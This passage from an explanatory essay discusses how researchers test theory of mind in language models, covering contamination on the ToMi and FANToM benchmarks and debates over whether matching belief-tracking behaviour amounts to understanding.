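Exposure to similar stories can raise a model's score even if the exact questions are new. Lu and colleagues trained models only on stories of the same kind as ToMi's, and the models improved greatly on the test. They report that the fine-tuning results held with only 800 training questions. Some of the smallest model's gain probably came from learning how to answer, because it originally scored 29.4%, which is lower than guessing between two containers would give.

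*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second generation of tests with questions guaranteed not to be in the models' training text. Such questions rule out memorised answers, but the plot may still be familiar to the model. Chen and colleagues thought this familiarity had helped GPT-4 on their newly written stories.

### Behaving like a belief tracker and having a theory of mind

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether a model answers as a system that tracks characters' beliefs would when the wording, the plot, the form of the question or what a character can see changes. Researchers can test this behaviour one change at a time without deciding what a mind is.

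Hu and colleagues separate three claims that people make when they say a model has a theory of mind. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people. A stronger one is that it uses the same computations. The strongest adds that these computations work like a theory of how mental states cause actions, which people use in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Psychologists disagree about whether people reason this way. Hu and colleagues prefer to evaluate computations, because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

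*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets a broader standard. A machine should keep updating its understanding of others through experience, use its own thinking to simulate those it knows nothing about, and be able to explain why people act as they do. ToMi and FANToM can't test most of this, because their characters are new to the model and it never encounters them again.

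Sceptics can argue that a model with perfect scores on both tests might only be checking who was present. Such a model might fail when the boxes are made of glass, or never act on what it says about others' beliefs. Kim and colleagues go further and write that AI models have no consciousness or true understanding of beliefs. Their experiments cannot support that claim, because they could still make it if a model answered every FANToM question correctly.

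People who think models track beliefs can reply that psychologists credit children with understanding false beliefs on much less evidence, and that adults also make mistakes when they know something a character doesn't. An ability can be real even if it is narrow and unreliable. Interventions on open models have shown that some of them use information about what a character saw. Steele and colleagues, who did some of this work, take no position on whether the internal states they found count as beliefs.

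Comparing language models with children is fair only up to a point. A four-year-old who passes the doll test also hides things, keeps secrets and tells people what they have missed, so the test answer is one sign among many that the child understands what others believe. The child also hasn't read thousands of stories about moved objects. When researchers have only a language model's answers, their conclusions depend much more on those answers.
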